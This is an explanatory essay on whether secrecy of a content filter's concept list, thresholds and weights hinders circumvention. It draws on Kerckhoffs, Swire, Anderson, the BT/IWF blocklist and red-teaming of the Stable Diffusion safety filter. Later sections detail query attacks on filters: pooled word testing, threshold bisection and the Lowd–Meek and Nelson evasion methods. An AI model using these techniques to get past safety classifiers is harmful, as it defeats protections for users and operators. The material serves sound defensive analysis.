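# Whether keeping a content filter's concept list secret makes it harder to circumvent

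## What a content filter can keep secret

A content filter is a system that blocks or removes text, images or web pages when they match a list or rule, or when a trained model flags them. Internet providers use filters to keep customers away from illegal pages, forums use them against abuse, and companies that run chatbots and image generators use them to stop some requests and outputs. Each filter has a concept list: the words, topics, addresses or categories that the operator wants to catch. Some operators publish this list, while others keep it secret, along with the settings that decide how close a match has to be, partly in the hope that people who don't know what the filter looks for will have more trouble getting past it. Security engineers tend to distrust that hope because of a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down in 1883, that a system should stay safe even when an enemy knows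 how it works. Operators can keep several different things about a filter secret, and some matter far more than others.

### Three kinds of filter

Suppose an online marketplace bans fireworks, and a seller posts the line "Garden rockets, box of ten, collection only".

The simplest filter splits a line into words, ignores capitals and plural endings, and checks each word for an exact match in a list. "Rocket" is on the list, so the marketplace refuses the listing. This method takes little computation but is rather crude. It also refuses a gardener selling rocket seedlings for salad, while a seller who calls fireworks "garden fizzers" gets through until somebody adds "fizzer" to the list.

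BT, one of the largest British internet providers, introduced a filter of this kind in 2004 to block web pages showing child sexual abuse. The page addresses came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds such images and works to have them removed. BT did not publish the design, so Clayton, in *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System*, pieced it together from several separate accounts. When a customer requests a page, the network first checks the numerical address of the server. If that server hosts nothing on the list, the request goes through as normal. Otherwise the network diverts it to a second machine, which turns the full page address into a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) and compares it with the hashes of the listed addresses. Clayton inferred the hashing from press reports of an "encrypted" list. If there is a match, the customer gets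 a "404" error, the usual notice for a missing page. Companies can check uploaded files in the same way against the IWF's hashes of criminal images and videos, which number 3,224,085 according to its *Our Dynamic Lists*.

Other filters compare meanings instead of spellings. They use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image so that similar meanings lie close together. The marketplace computes embeddings for "fireworks", "explosives" and its other concepts once, and stores them. When the seller's line arrives, the filter computes its embedding $x$ and compares it with each stored embedding $c_i$. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The filter blocks the listing if, for at least one concept $i$,

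$$\frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert} > t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Say the line scores 0.83 against "fireworks" and the threshold is 0.80: the marketplace refuses it. "Garden fizzers" might still score 0.81 if the rest of the listing mentions a fuse, and the salad seedlings perhaps 0.30. The method extends to pictures if the embedding model has learned from images and their captions together, because a photograph then lands near the words that describe it. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter of that sort, which Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the source code.

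A trained classifier has no stored list to compare against. Its developers collect thousands of listings, label each one as allowed or forbidden, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its output mostly agrees with the labels. If the model gives the seller's line a score of 0.94, a marketplace that blocks anything over 0.90 will block it. A model that scores requests or outputs for harmfulness in this way is called a safety classifier. The concept list still exists as the labellers' instructions, but inside the model it is only a pattern in the weights. An operator can also set two thresholds and send the cases in between to people. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) that combines several models and sends the inputs it marks as uncertain to human analysts.

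### What there is to hide

The marketplace's policy, "no fireworks", is the least useful thing to hide. Sellers need to read the rule to follow it, and it tells this seller only that his rockets are not allowed. The concept list helps him more. If the filter looks for exact matches, he can see from the list that "fizzer" is missing. If it measures similarity, the list helps him less, because the filter tends to place a synonym close to the word it replaces, but he still learns which subjects the operator forgot.

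Knowing that the threshold is 0.80 does not help a seller who cannot compute his listing's score. But if the marketplace uses a publicly available embedding model, he can run the model himself and, with the concept list and the threshold, edit his listing until it scores 0.79. A classifier's weights give him nearly everything he needs, and with them he can test ten thousand wordings in an evening without the marketplace noticing.

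An operator who keeps the weights secret may still reveal the score. If the refusal shows "fireworks: 0.83" and the next draft scores 0.81, the seller knows that his edit helped. The marketplace could also conceal the block itself by showing the seller his listing as live while hiding it from every buyer. He would wait some days for a sale before he suspected anything, and he would have to wait as long again after each new attempt.

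In practice, operators disclose some details of their filtering and keep others secret. BT once returned a 404 error for blocked pages, which concealed the block because customers could not tell it from a dead link. By about 2013 it had begun to show a warning message instead, according to IICSA's *Preventing access to indecent images of children*, part of a British public inquiry. The IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice* now recommends a page that tells users their provider has denied access, gives the reason and explains how to appeal. The charity also discloses its criteria for listing a page, the list's length (6,923 addresses on an average day in 2025) and how often the list changes (twice a day). However, its licence requires companies to keep the entries confidential and secure.

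### How close an attacker can get

Security writers call anyone who tries to defeat a system an attacker. An attacker with white-box access has the filter itself and can inspect it or run it freely. (NIST defines the term more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data.) A filter that ships inside a program gives everyone who installs the program something close to white-box access, however well the developer has disguised the list.

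With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see what the filter does. How much he learns depends on the reply. If the filter returns scores, he can make many small changes, note which of them lower the score most, and so estimate the best direction in which to change the input. If it returns only yes or no, he learns far less, because he usually learns nothing from an attempt unless the answer changes. He then has to find an input that passes and adjust it step by step along the border between passing and blocked inputs, towards the content he wants to post.

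Many cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows the type of model but not its weights. Black-box attacks also vary. *SoK* (Suya, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, sorts them by how detailed the feedback is, whether the attacker can keep querying, and the amount and quality of other data he has. A marketplace that suspends a seller after five refusals gives him far less feedback than one that lets him keep trying. The attacker's own data is easy to overlook because the operator doesn't control it. Someone who has a similar classifier can develop an attack on it and then use that attack against the hidden one. NIST calls this transfer, and in some versions the attacker doesn't query the target while preparing.

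### Two aims

An attacker may want to learn what is on a hidden concept list (list recovery) or to get content past the filter meant to stop it, with or without knowing the list (circumvention). NIST similarly separates evasion, which it classes among attacks that make a model misbehave, from model extraction, which it classes among attacks that leak information about the model.

Recovering a filter's list does not necessarily let someone circumvent the filter. A BT customer who discovers that an address is on the list still cannot open it through BT in the ordinary way, because the filter still returns an error. Clayton showed by experiment that a customer could use the filter's behaviour to compile a list of blocked sites. He did not test any way of getting past the filter, since a successful test would have meant downloading illegal images, a serious crime, so his case for circumvention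 rests on reasoning about the design. One route he discusses is sending traffic through an outside relay, which does not depend on what the list contains.

People can also circumvent a filter without knowing its concept list. Rando and colleagues got forbidden images past Stable Diffusion's filter with a general method that required no knowledge of the hidden concepts. NIST recounts a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 4,600 samples that the phishing detector mentioned above had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive the detector, using simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring. The sample is biased, because it would not include cleverer attacks that the detector confidently classified as harmless. Still, people were evidently trying to beat a commercial classifier and showed no sign of special knowledge about it.

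A hidden list can also be incomplete. The IWF keeps a second list, of the code words that offenders use to search for or trade abuse images. IICSA heard that in May 2019 this list contained just under 500 terms, and that the charity had another 8,500 it lacked the staff to assess. If even a fraction of those were code words in use, people were getting past a list they had never seen.

The usual argument for keeping the list secret is most plausible for exact-match filters. With these filters, recovering the list comes closest to circumventing the filter, because a person who has the list only needs to pick a word that is not on it.

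### Why operators keep lists closed

One of operators' two reasons for secrecy is to make evasion harder. IWF (2020) described offenders who keep changing their language to avoid detection, and one of its staff called the contest "an arms race". Offenders already know their own code words, but a secret list can keep them from learning which words analysts have worked out and therefore which ones to drop. The IWF supplies its keyword list only to members, but it doesn't give the arms race as the reason for that restriction.

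The other reason is to keep an offensive or dangerous list out of circulation. A published list of addresses of abuse images would help people find them. Stable Diffusion's developers had a similar but milder concern, telling Rando and colleagues that they had disguised the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers considered this a valid point but thought the drawbacks outweighed it.

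Secrecy can be meant to make a filter harder to circumvent or to keep its list out of circulation, and its success at each is best judged separately. If someone recovers and publishes the list, secrecy has failed at the second purpose, even if no forbidden image ever gets past the filter. A filter that people circumvent every day may still have kept its list out of circulation.

### Who is trying, and what secrecy adds

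The value of keeping something secret is how much harder the filter is to circumvent than it would be if the operator published it. The added difficulty may be more time, more money or a greater risk of getting caught. The comparison is needed because a filter can be very hard to circumvent for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

People who certify secure hardware already count secrecy as one of several obstacles to an attack. Under the general method of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, evaluators rate an attack's difficulty by adding up points. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, assigns 0 to 11 points for the knowledge of the target that the attack requires, with 0 for public information. Time can add up to 19 points and expertise up to 8. These values shouldn't be applied to content filters, but treating secrecy as a real,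 limited obstacle is a more useful starting point than calling it either worthless or sufficient.

Secrecy hinders some people more than others. Suppose finding a wording that passes the filter takes a seller forty attempts and three hours without the list, but five minutes with it. A casual user gives up after the third refusal, so secrecy stops him. A persistent individual spends the three hours, and also loses three accounts if the marketplace suspends each one after ten refusals. In an organised group of two hundred sellers, one member can do the work and share the wording, which averages less than a minute per seller. Secrecy makes no difference to someone who merely comes across a blocked page, because the filter stops him whether or not the list is public.

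ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out a scoring method for certifiers in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The method rates the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it once somebody has published a script. Repeating an attack generally earns no points if discovering it exposed a master key common to every device. A concept list is somewhat like that master key, because the same list usually applies to every user of a service. However, ENISA calls full sharing of discoveries a worst case, since rival criminal organisations may keep theirs to themselves.

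The IWF says that blocking protects users from inadvertent access, but that no known technology can effectively shut out criminals who are actively looking for the material. This judgement covers blocking as a whole and leaves open how many hours a secret list might delay someone less determined.

How much those hours matter also depends on how long the secret stays useful. ENISA gives the example of a card whose individual keys the system deactivates within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week to extract them is useless. If the card holds keys that the whole system shares, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. The seller's three hours are a much more serious obstacle if the marketplace changes its list every night than if it changes the list once a year.

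## The arguments of security engineers

Some military authorities of the 1880s argued that orders in the field mattered to the enemy for three or four hours at most, so an army could make do with a cipher that took that long to break, especially if it could change the key at will. A key is the short secret, shared by sender and receiver, that determines how the cipher scrambles a message. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, found this argument plausible at first but wrong on reflection. Some messages matter for longer than a day, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has broken one message, he can immediately read every later message in the same key. Kerckhoffs thought an army must be able to change keys, but he called this a deceptive advantage because nobody could count on doing it in the middle of a long campaign.

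### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set six requirements for an army cipher. The second, which engineers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that people must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

Kerckhoffs specified that he objected to secrecy of the material part of the system (the tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices needed to use it), not of the key. Even if every clerk is loyal, an army that gives such things to many officers may lose one in any engagement. He thought this was reason enough to condemn codebooks. A codebook is probably the closest thing he knew to a concept list, since it is a long document, the same for everybody, that many people have to hold.

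Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the principle a mathematical form in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He treats a cipher as a set of possible transformations, with the key determining which one is used. He assumes that the enemy knows the whole set and how likely each key is, but not which key is in use. He answers the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system by saying that uncertainty about the type of cipher can count as part of the key. He also calls the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer has to expect that the enemy will find the system out eventually. He doesn't estimate how long that takes, which is what a filter's operator would most like to know.

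NIST's *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008) similarly says that security "should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components". The guide is about web, email and file servers, so its advice doesn't necessarily apply to a filter, where one of the components is a list of things to block.

Petitcolas (2023) concludes in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and its owner should be able to replace them easily. He adds on his website that designers have to treat the method as public while they create it, but that this doesn't necessarily mean it should be public. An operator can therefore follow Kerckhoffs' principle and still keep the concept list secret, provided the filter would work acceptably if the list leaked.

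### Testing a concept list as a key

Passwords and keys are secret, but security engineers do not call them "security through obscurity" because a good one is hard to guess, easy to replace and separate from the system's design. If a concept list had the same properties, the operator could treat it as a key and keep it secret without violating Kerckhoffs's principle.

A key of 128 random bits has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and with a good cipher a guess that gets 127 of the bits right is as useless as any other. A concept list looks even harder to guess. If the marketplace picked 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible lists would be

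$$\binom{10000}{20} \approx 4 \times 10^{61}$$

But the seller can test one word at a time instead of guessing the whole list. Each refusal identifies one entry, so 10,000 attempts are enough to recover all 20. In practice he needs far fewer, because the marketplace did not pick its words at random. Anyone who reads "no fireworks" will start with words like "rocket". Shannon's own example shows that a large number of possibilities can give little protection. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, yet English is so regular that about 30 letters of intercepted text usually leave only one solution.

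The threshold is easier to discover. At two decimal places it has 101 possible values, so a seller who can compute his own scores could in principle find it in seven attempts by halving the range each time.

A leaked key is easy to replace, because any random key works as well as any other. The marketplace can't replace "rocket" in the same way, because people will go on selling rockets. It can add words to close the gaps that a leaked list reveals, but somebody has to find and check each one, and the IWF's backlog of 8,500 unassessed code words suggests that this takes a lot of work. Changing a threshold takes seconds, but only a few values work well. At 0.60 the filter might refuse half the gardening section, and at 0.95 it might let most of the fireworks through.

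The list is closer to a key in being separate from the design. In an exact-match filter, it is a file that the operator can edit without changing the program. With a trained classifier, the operator may have to retrain the model to change what it blocks. But even a separate file is more like ENISA's master key than an ordinary key, because two people who use the same cipher choose different keys.

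A concept list is therefore a poor key, so a filter's security should not depend on keeping the list secret. Secrecy may still make the filter harder to circumvent.

### Doctorow and Muffett

In August 2022 two people who know security engineering well argued about this in public. Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, began the argument with *Content moderation is a security problem*, a post on his blog Pluralistic. Many of a moderator's tasks, such as calming a quarrel, involve no attacker, but some users deliberately misspell words, speak in euphemisms, alter videos or run false accounts to get around the rules. Doctorow argues that dealing with these users is a security problem and that the lessons of security should apply to it.

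Doctorow argues that designers are bad judges of their own work. Anyone can build a system that they can't break themselves, so designers need hostile outsiders to look for the flaws. Large technology companies accept this for encryption and would never use a secret algorithm that outsiders hadn't examined. Yet he says companies such as Facebook keep both their moderation rules and their detection tools secret, and treat the abuse that still gets through as a reason for more secrecy.

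Doctorow grants that secrecy foils attackers who can't work out the design, but he argues that it helps those who can. Burglars who can open a hotel safe want the trick to stay secret, because guests who heard of it would stop putting valuables inside. Similarly, committed abusers have time to open throwaway accounts and learn by trial and error what counts as harassment. They can then do things that their targets experience as harassment but moderators don't punish. They can also provoke a target into breaking a rule the target has never seen, then report the breach, citing the exact rule. Doctorow urges companies to adopt the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for open and accountable moderation.

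Alec Muffett used to write software for Facebook's Site Integrity team that supplied signals for detecting abuse. In *Abuse Prevention is Tradecraft*, he replies that half of Doctorow's factual claim is false, because Facebook publishes at great length what will get a user removed, apparently including earlier versions of the rules. He agrees that companies withhold their detection methods, but thinks they are right to.

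Muffett denies that keeping abuse-detection methods secret is security through obscurity, which he compares to leaving a spare key under the doormat, where anyone who learns the trick can bypass every other protection of the house. Abuse detection combines many signals, none of which is decisive alone, and staff adjust the methods from week to week. He compares the signals to a poker player's "tells", the small habits that reveal a bluff, which an opponent can exploit only while the player doesn't know about them. Muffett calls this information asymmetry, and in a comment under the post he gives a login password as another example. He expects that if platforms published their methods in full, a crisis of abuse would follow, and then political demands for remedies such as compulsory digital identity cards.

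Muffett and Doctorow disagree about whether the rules are secret. Muffett is right that Facebook publishes rules, but a commenter on his post pointed out that the rules moderators apply often differ from the published ones. The abusers Doctorow describes are learning the rules as applied. Muffett half agrees with him, conceding that abusers can infer the current rules well enough to stop just short of a known slur. He takes this as a case for finer-grained and better-funded moderation, partly in the hands of the communities themselves, rather than for more disclosure.

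They also disagree about whether companies should publish their detection methods, but Doctorow is mostly talking about rules and Muffett about the signals used to detect violations. Doctorow's best example is the victim who doesn't know which rule she is about to break. A company could explain its rules to her without revealing how it spots false accounts. Muffett's best example is the tell, and Doctorow doesn't show that victims would gain much from knowing such signals. Neither man offers figures on how much abuse secrecy prevents or causes.

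Muffett overstates his case when he compares signals to passwords, because companies don't pick signals at random and can't simply generate a new one when one leaks. His stronger point is that the signals change weekly. How much a leak matters also depends on how hard the signal is to fake. A seller who learns that the marketplace distrusts day-old accounts still has to wait, while one who learns that it distrusts the word "fizzer" can drop the word. Combining signals doesn't in itself require secrecy, since SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, publishes its rules and their weights.

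A concept list falls between the two layers. It shows what the operator forbids, as a rule does, but its exact wording also gives clues about how the filter detects forbidden content.

### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships." Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when each is right in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004). He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. The answers give four cases, applied to the marketplace in the last column below.

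| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from the marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source | little | much | the written policy on fireworks |
| Military | much | little | this week's signals for spotting false accounts |
| Information Sharing | much | much | the exact-match word list |
| Public Domain | little | little | product names from any fireworks catalogue |

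The word list is a harder case because publishing it would help both attackers and defenders. Sellers of fireworks could see which words are missing, but gardeners could point out the mistake about salad rocket and other marketplaces could suggest additions. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when they are numerous, when no one can order them to adopt a fix, and when they can't be reached without also reaching the attackers. The IWF can reach defenders separately because it supplies its lists to member companies under licence, but the marketplace can't show its list only to honest sellers.

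Swire's other idea is about repeated attacks. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an early draft of the same work, describes a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in. If he survives, he will walk around it next time, and he can tell his friends or post its location on the internet. Swire wrote in a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list that computer security often differs from physical security in that attackers try many times, learn from each attempt, and talk to each other.

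When a filter responds immediately, a seller can keep posting until his accounts run out, learn something from each refusal, and share what he learns. A refusal also harms him much less than falling into a pit would.

Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which a trespasser can pass many times without learning that it exists. In the review *Swire on Disclosure*, the security engineer Shostack (2004) explains that Swire uses $L$ for the amount an attacker learns from each attack and ranks it only as high or low. Secrecy is most useful when $L$ is low. In a comment on Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that $L$ is often hard to estimate and said that surveillance seemed the one clear case for keeping methods secret. Muffett's signals can work like the camera if the company waits before it acts. If a spammer loses fifty accounts one week after using them, he will struggle to tell which habit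 gave him away. A word filter can work this way only if it hides the block from the seller.

The defender can also dig several pits, or fill in old ones and dig new ones between attacks, so that each attack is like a first attack again. This works less well for a threshold. Suppose the marketplace picks a new threshold between 0.76 and 0.84 every night. A listing that scores 0.79 passes on some nights and fails on others, which confuses the seller. But if he keeps editing until it scores 0.75, it passes every night. The seller has to do some extra editing, and the marketplace wrongly refuses more listings on nights when the threshold is low.

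Aitel (2004), a security researcher on the same mailing list, objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs, so no attack on software is really a first-time attack. Swire answered that this argument fails when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. Aitel is right about a filter that ships inside a product, and Swire is right about a filter that runs on a company's server and suspends suspicious accounts.

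### When openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argues in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He thought people were wrong to ask which of the two it helps.

His argument starts from the way testers find bugs in a large program. They find the obvious ones within minutes and then need longer and longer for each of the rest. If the vendor fixes every bug as it turns up, the chance that the next test causes a security failure after $t$ hours of testing is roughly $K/t$, where $K$ depends on how good the program was at the start. Now close the design, so that everyone needs $\lambda$ times as long to find a bug. The defenders' $t$ hours achieve only what $t/\lambda$ hours would have achieved before, so more bugs remain. But the attackers are slower by the same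 factor, and the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

With $\lambda = 7$, a bug that took ten minutes to find takes over an hour, whoever is looking for it.

The result depends on four assumptions: there are enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, people test at random, the vendor fixes the bugs they find, and the closed design hinders defenders as much as attackers. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) complains that some readers read the theorem as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. He had meant it as a baseline, to direct attention to whatever breaks the equivalence in a real case.

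For a filter, secrecy doesn't slow attackers and defenders equally, for several reasons. The operator's own staff have the list, so secrecy doesn't slow them. If they did all the testing, secrecy would slow only the attackers, by the factor $\lambda$, and the failure rate would fall to $K/\lambda t$. Anderson doubts that this advantage lasts with commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers, working without the source code, soon contribute far more than a few dozen insiders. But the outsiders who help a marketplace are often buyers who report a firework listing, and they don't need the list for that. Independent researchers do need it, or have to reconstruct it. In this respect, secrecy probably hinders attackers more than defenders, although it deprives the operator of some expert criticism.

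A filter with many gaps favours the attacker. Anderson describes a system with a million bugs, each so rare that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. An attacker looking for any one of them succeeds after about a thousand hours, while a defender who spends a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of having found that particular bug first. Every wording that gets past a filter is such a bug, and a language has an enormous number of them, many easy to find. Secrecy therefore multiplies a search time that is already short. If a seller with the list needs five minutes to find a gap and secrecy makes him seven times slower, he needs thirty-five minutes.

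Some evidence from software suggests that disclosure speeds up attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compares attacks on software flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack was higher. This counts against any claim that publication is harmless. It is weaker evidence about concept lists, because attackers who have a list of blocked words must still find a word that isn't on it, whereas a flaw report identifies the weakness directly.

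### Secrecy as one layer

The NIST guide that warns against depending on secrecy also recommends defence in depth. Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to layer their protections so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the rest, and to ensure that breaking in takes more work than the attacker would gain from it. Secrecy can add to that work without being the only protection. A wiki article on *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The British were delayed for a time because they didn't know how the keyboard was wired to the rotors, even though this wiring was fixed and not part of the key. The article still warns readers not to rely on such secrets.

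Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of firework listings get past the marketplace's word filter when its list is secret and 50% when it is public. If a second filter that compares meanings lets through a quarter of those listings, a leak of the word list raises the overall share from 5% to 12.5%, which is unwelcome but much less damaging than a rise from 20% to 50%. This calculation assumes that the two filters fail independently. If one document holds both the word list and the second filter's concepts and thresholds, a single leak weakens both filters.

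The main objection to keeping secrecy as an extra layer is that operators come to rely on it. Kerckhoffs had seen this happen during the Russo-Turkish war of the 1870s, when a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer read the dispatch within a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed such misplaced confidence partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking.

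Anderson reports the same habit among vendors of security products, who often kept quiet about bugs and fixed them only when forced to, for instance by television coverage. One company spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame. Swire expected companies with monopoly power, and government agencies, to hide more than is good for society, since they face less pressure from competitors. Anderson and Swire were writing about software and institutions in general, and filter operators may be more careful. But they face the same temptation, because it is easy to put off fixing a gap that no outsider can document.

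An operator can measure how far it relies on secrecy by giving its own testers the list and the thresholds, then comparing how much forbidden material they get through with how much a second group gets through without the list. The difference is the protection secrecy adds against people of that skill in the time they had. The first group's result is roughly what the operator can expect after a leak. If that is intolerable, the filter needs work even if the list never leaks.

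## What theory says an attacker can learn from a filter's answers

The seller can recover a secret list of 17 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 by testing each word separately, which takes 10,000 attempts, even though there are about $2^{177}$ possible lists. Security engineers call this a dictionary attack, and they call a system whose ordinary replies reveal a secret an oracle. The number of replies an attacker needs depends heavily on whether he wants to recover the list or only to get a listing past the filter.

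### Recovering a list or a threshold

Each reply is a yes or a no, so it can at best halve the number of lists that are still possible, and no method can be sure of finding the 17 words in fewer than 178 tests. The seller can get close to that by putting many words in one listing. If he pastes in half the vocabulary and the marketplace refuses, that half contains at least one word on the list. Fourteen halvings are enough to isolate one word, because $2^{14}$ is 16,384 and the vocabulary has only 10,000 words. He then leaves that word out and starts again, so finding all 17 takes about 240 tests, plus one after each find to check whether any are left. A limit of 100 words per listing barely slows him down, because he needs 100 listings to cover the vocabulary and then about seven more for each word on the list.

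If the filter ships inside a program that the attacker can run a thousand times a second, he doesn't need to pool words, because testing 10,000 words one at a time takes ten seconds. On a service that allows 100 queries a day per account, the same tests take 100 days with one account or ten days with ten. Pooling the words cuts this to about three days on one account. Clayton's experiment on BT's filter also used the system as an oracle, and it likewise had to go through the operator's live service.

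Pooling does expose the seller to more refusals. Testing words one at a time triggers only 17 refusals in 10,000 queries, while pooling triggers well over a hundred in about 250. If the marketplace suspends an account after ten refusals, the seller loses one account with single-word testing and a dozen or more with pooling. An operator will miss single-word testing by counting only refusals, and may miss pooling by counting only queries.

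*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) generalizes the calculation. An attacker can learn any rule of the form "block if any listed word appears" exactly, with one query for each word in the vocabulary. If the filter blocks only when $k$ particular words appear together, testing every combination takes a number of queries that grows like $n^k$, where $n$ is the size of the vocabulary. For pairs from 10,000 words, that is about 50 million queries, or nearly 1,400 years at 100 a day. Pooling would shorten this too, but rules about combinations still make a list much harder to recover. They would also avoid wrongly blocking the gardener who mentions salad rocket.

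Repeatedly halving the range locates a threshold to within 0.01 in seven answers, since $2^7$ is 128, and three more narrow it to 0.001. This assumes that the seller can submit listings with whatever scores he chooses, such as 0.50 and then 0.75. With text he usually can't. Changing one word may take a listing from 0.83 to 0.71, and he may not be able to think of any wording that scores in between. If the first version is blocked and the second passes, he knows only that the threshold lies between the two scores, but he already has the passing listing he wanted.

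### Getting past a filter without learning all of it

Lowd and Meek were interested in an attacker who wants to get something specific past the filter and cares how much he has to change it. They describe each message by $n$ features, such as which words it contains. If $x^a$ is the message he would ideally send, the cost of sending $x$ instead is

$$a(x) = \sum_{i} a_i \, \lvert x_i - x_i^a \rvert$$

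where $a_i$ is how much it hurts him to change feature $i$. For the seller, losing "rocket" costs more than losing "lovely". The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through.

The attacker starts with one blocked message and one allowed message and can query the filter about any others. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if he can always find an allowed message of minimal cost within a limited number of queries. That number must grow only polynomially (like $n^2$ or $n^3$, not $2^n$) with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two messages. If he can always get within $k$ times the minimal cost under the same limit, the class is ACRE $k$-learnable. He doesn't have to reconstruct the filter. For example, an attacker who doesn't care what his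 message looks like needs no queries, because he already has one that passes.

Their main results are about linear classifiers, which give every feature a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked like this. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker changes the blocked message into the allowed one a feature at a time until the answer changes. This takes at most $n$ queries and identifies one feature that matters. He adjusts that feature until the message is right at the threshold, then measures how far each of the other features has to move to change the answer, which reveals its relative weight. Finally, he starts again from his ideal message and changes only the feature that gives the most benefit for its cost. This gets him as close to the minimal cost as he likes.

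The problem is harder when each word can only be present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word may matter only in combination with one exact set of others. The attacker can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes count equally. He starts from the allowed message and undoes its differences from his ideal one wherever the filter still lets it through. He also tries replacing two changes with a single different one, and stops when neither step reduces the number of changes.

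Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, using about 290,000 features. One was a naive Bayes model and the other a maximum entropy model, two standard ways of setting the weights. The simulated attacker knew only a list of English words: a dictionary of 23,000, the 1,000 most common in the training messages, or 1,000 picked at random. The last column below shows how long the median number of queries would take at 100 a day.

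| Words the attacker knew | Filter | Median changes to the message | Median queries | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 7 years |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 3 years |
| 1,000 most common | naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 8 months |
| 1,000 most common | maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 100 days |
| 1,000 at random | naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 8 months |
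| 1,000 at random | maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 90 days |

At least half the messages found were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. An attacker who knew 1,000 random words did nearly as well as one who knew 23,000, so hiding which features the filter uses would not have helped much. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think he could usually have fixed this by starting from another pair of messages. They also say they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and that an attacker who knew something about spam could use far fewer queries. The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long a daily limit would delay him.

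Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that getting past a filter can take far fewer queries than learning where its boundary lies. They consider filters for which either the blocked region or the allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Reconstructing such a region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but the attacker needs only one allowed point close to what he wants to send.

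Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker wants the smallest total change that gets past the filter. He picks an amount $C$ and tries changing each of the $D$ features by $C$, up and down, one at a time. If the filter blocks all $2D$ attempts, then by convexity it also blocks every combination of changes that adds up to $C$, so he needs a total change larger than $C$. If one attempt passes, he needs no more than $C$. He then tries an amount between his two bounds. With 100 features and a minimum that he initially knows only to within a factor of 16, five rounds bring him within 10% of that minimum. That takes at most 1,000 queries, or ten days at 100 a day. Nelson and colleagues give a refined version that needs fewer queries when high precision is required, and they prove that every method needs at least $D$ queries in the worst case.

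This depends on measuring cost by adding up the changes to each feature. If the attacker instead measures straight-line distance, the worst case is at least

$$\left( \frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1} \right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries to get within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the minimum. For 100 features and a margin of 10% that is about $10^{37}$, which is hopeless. For a margin of 100%, so that he accepts paying twice the minimum, it drops to about 1.3 million. An attacker who isn't fussy has a much easier time.

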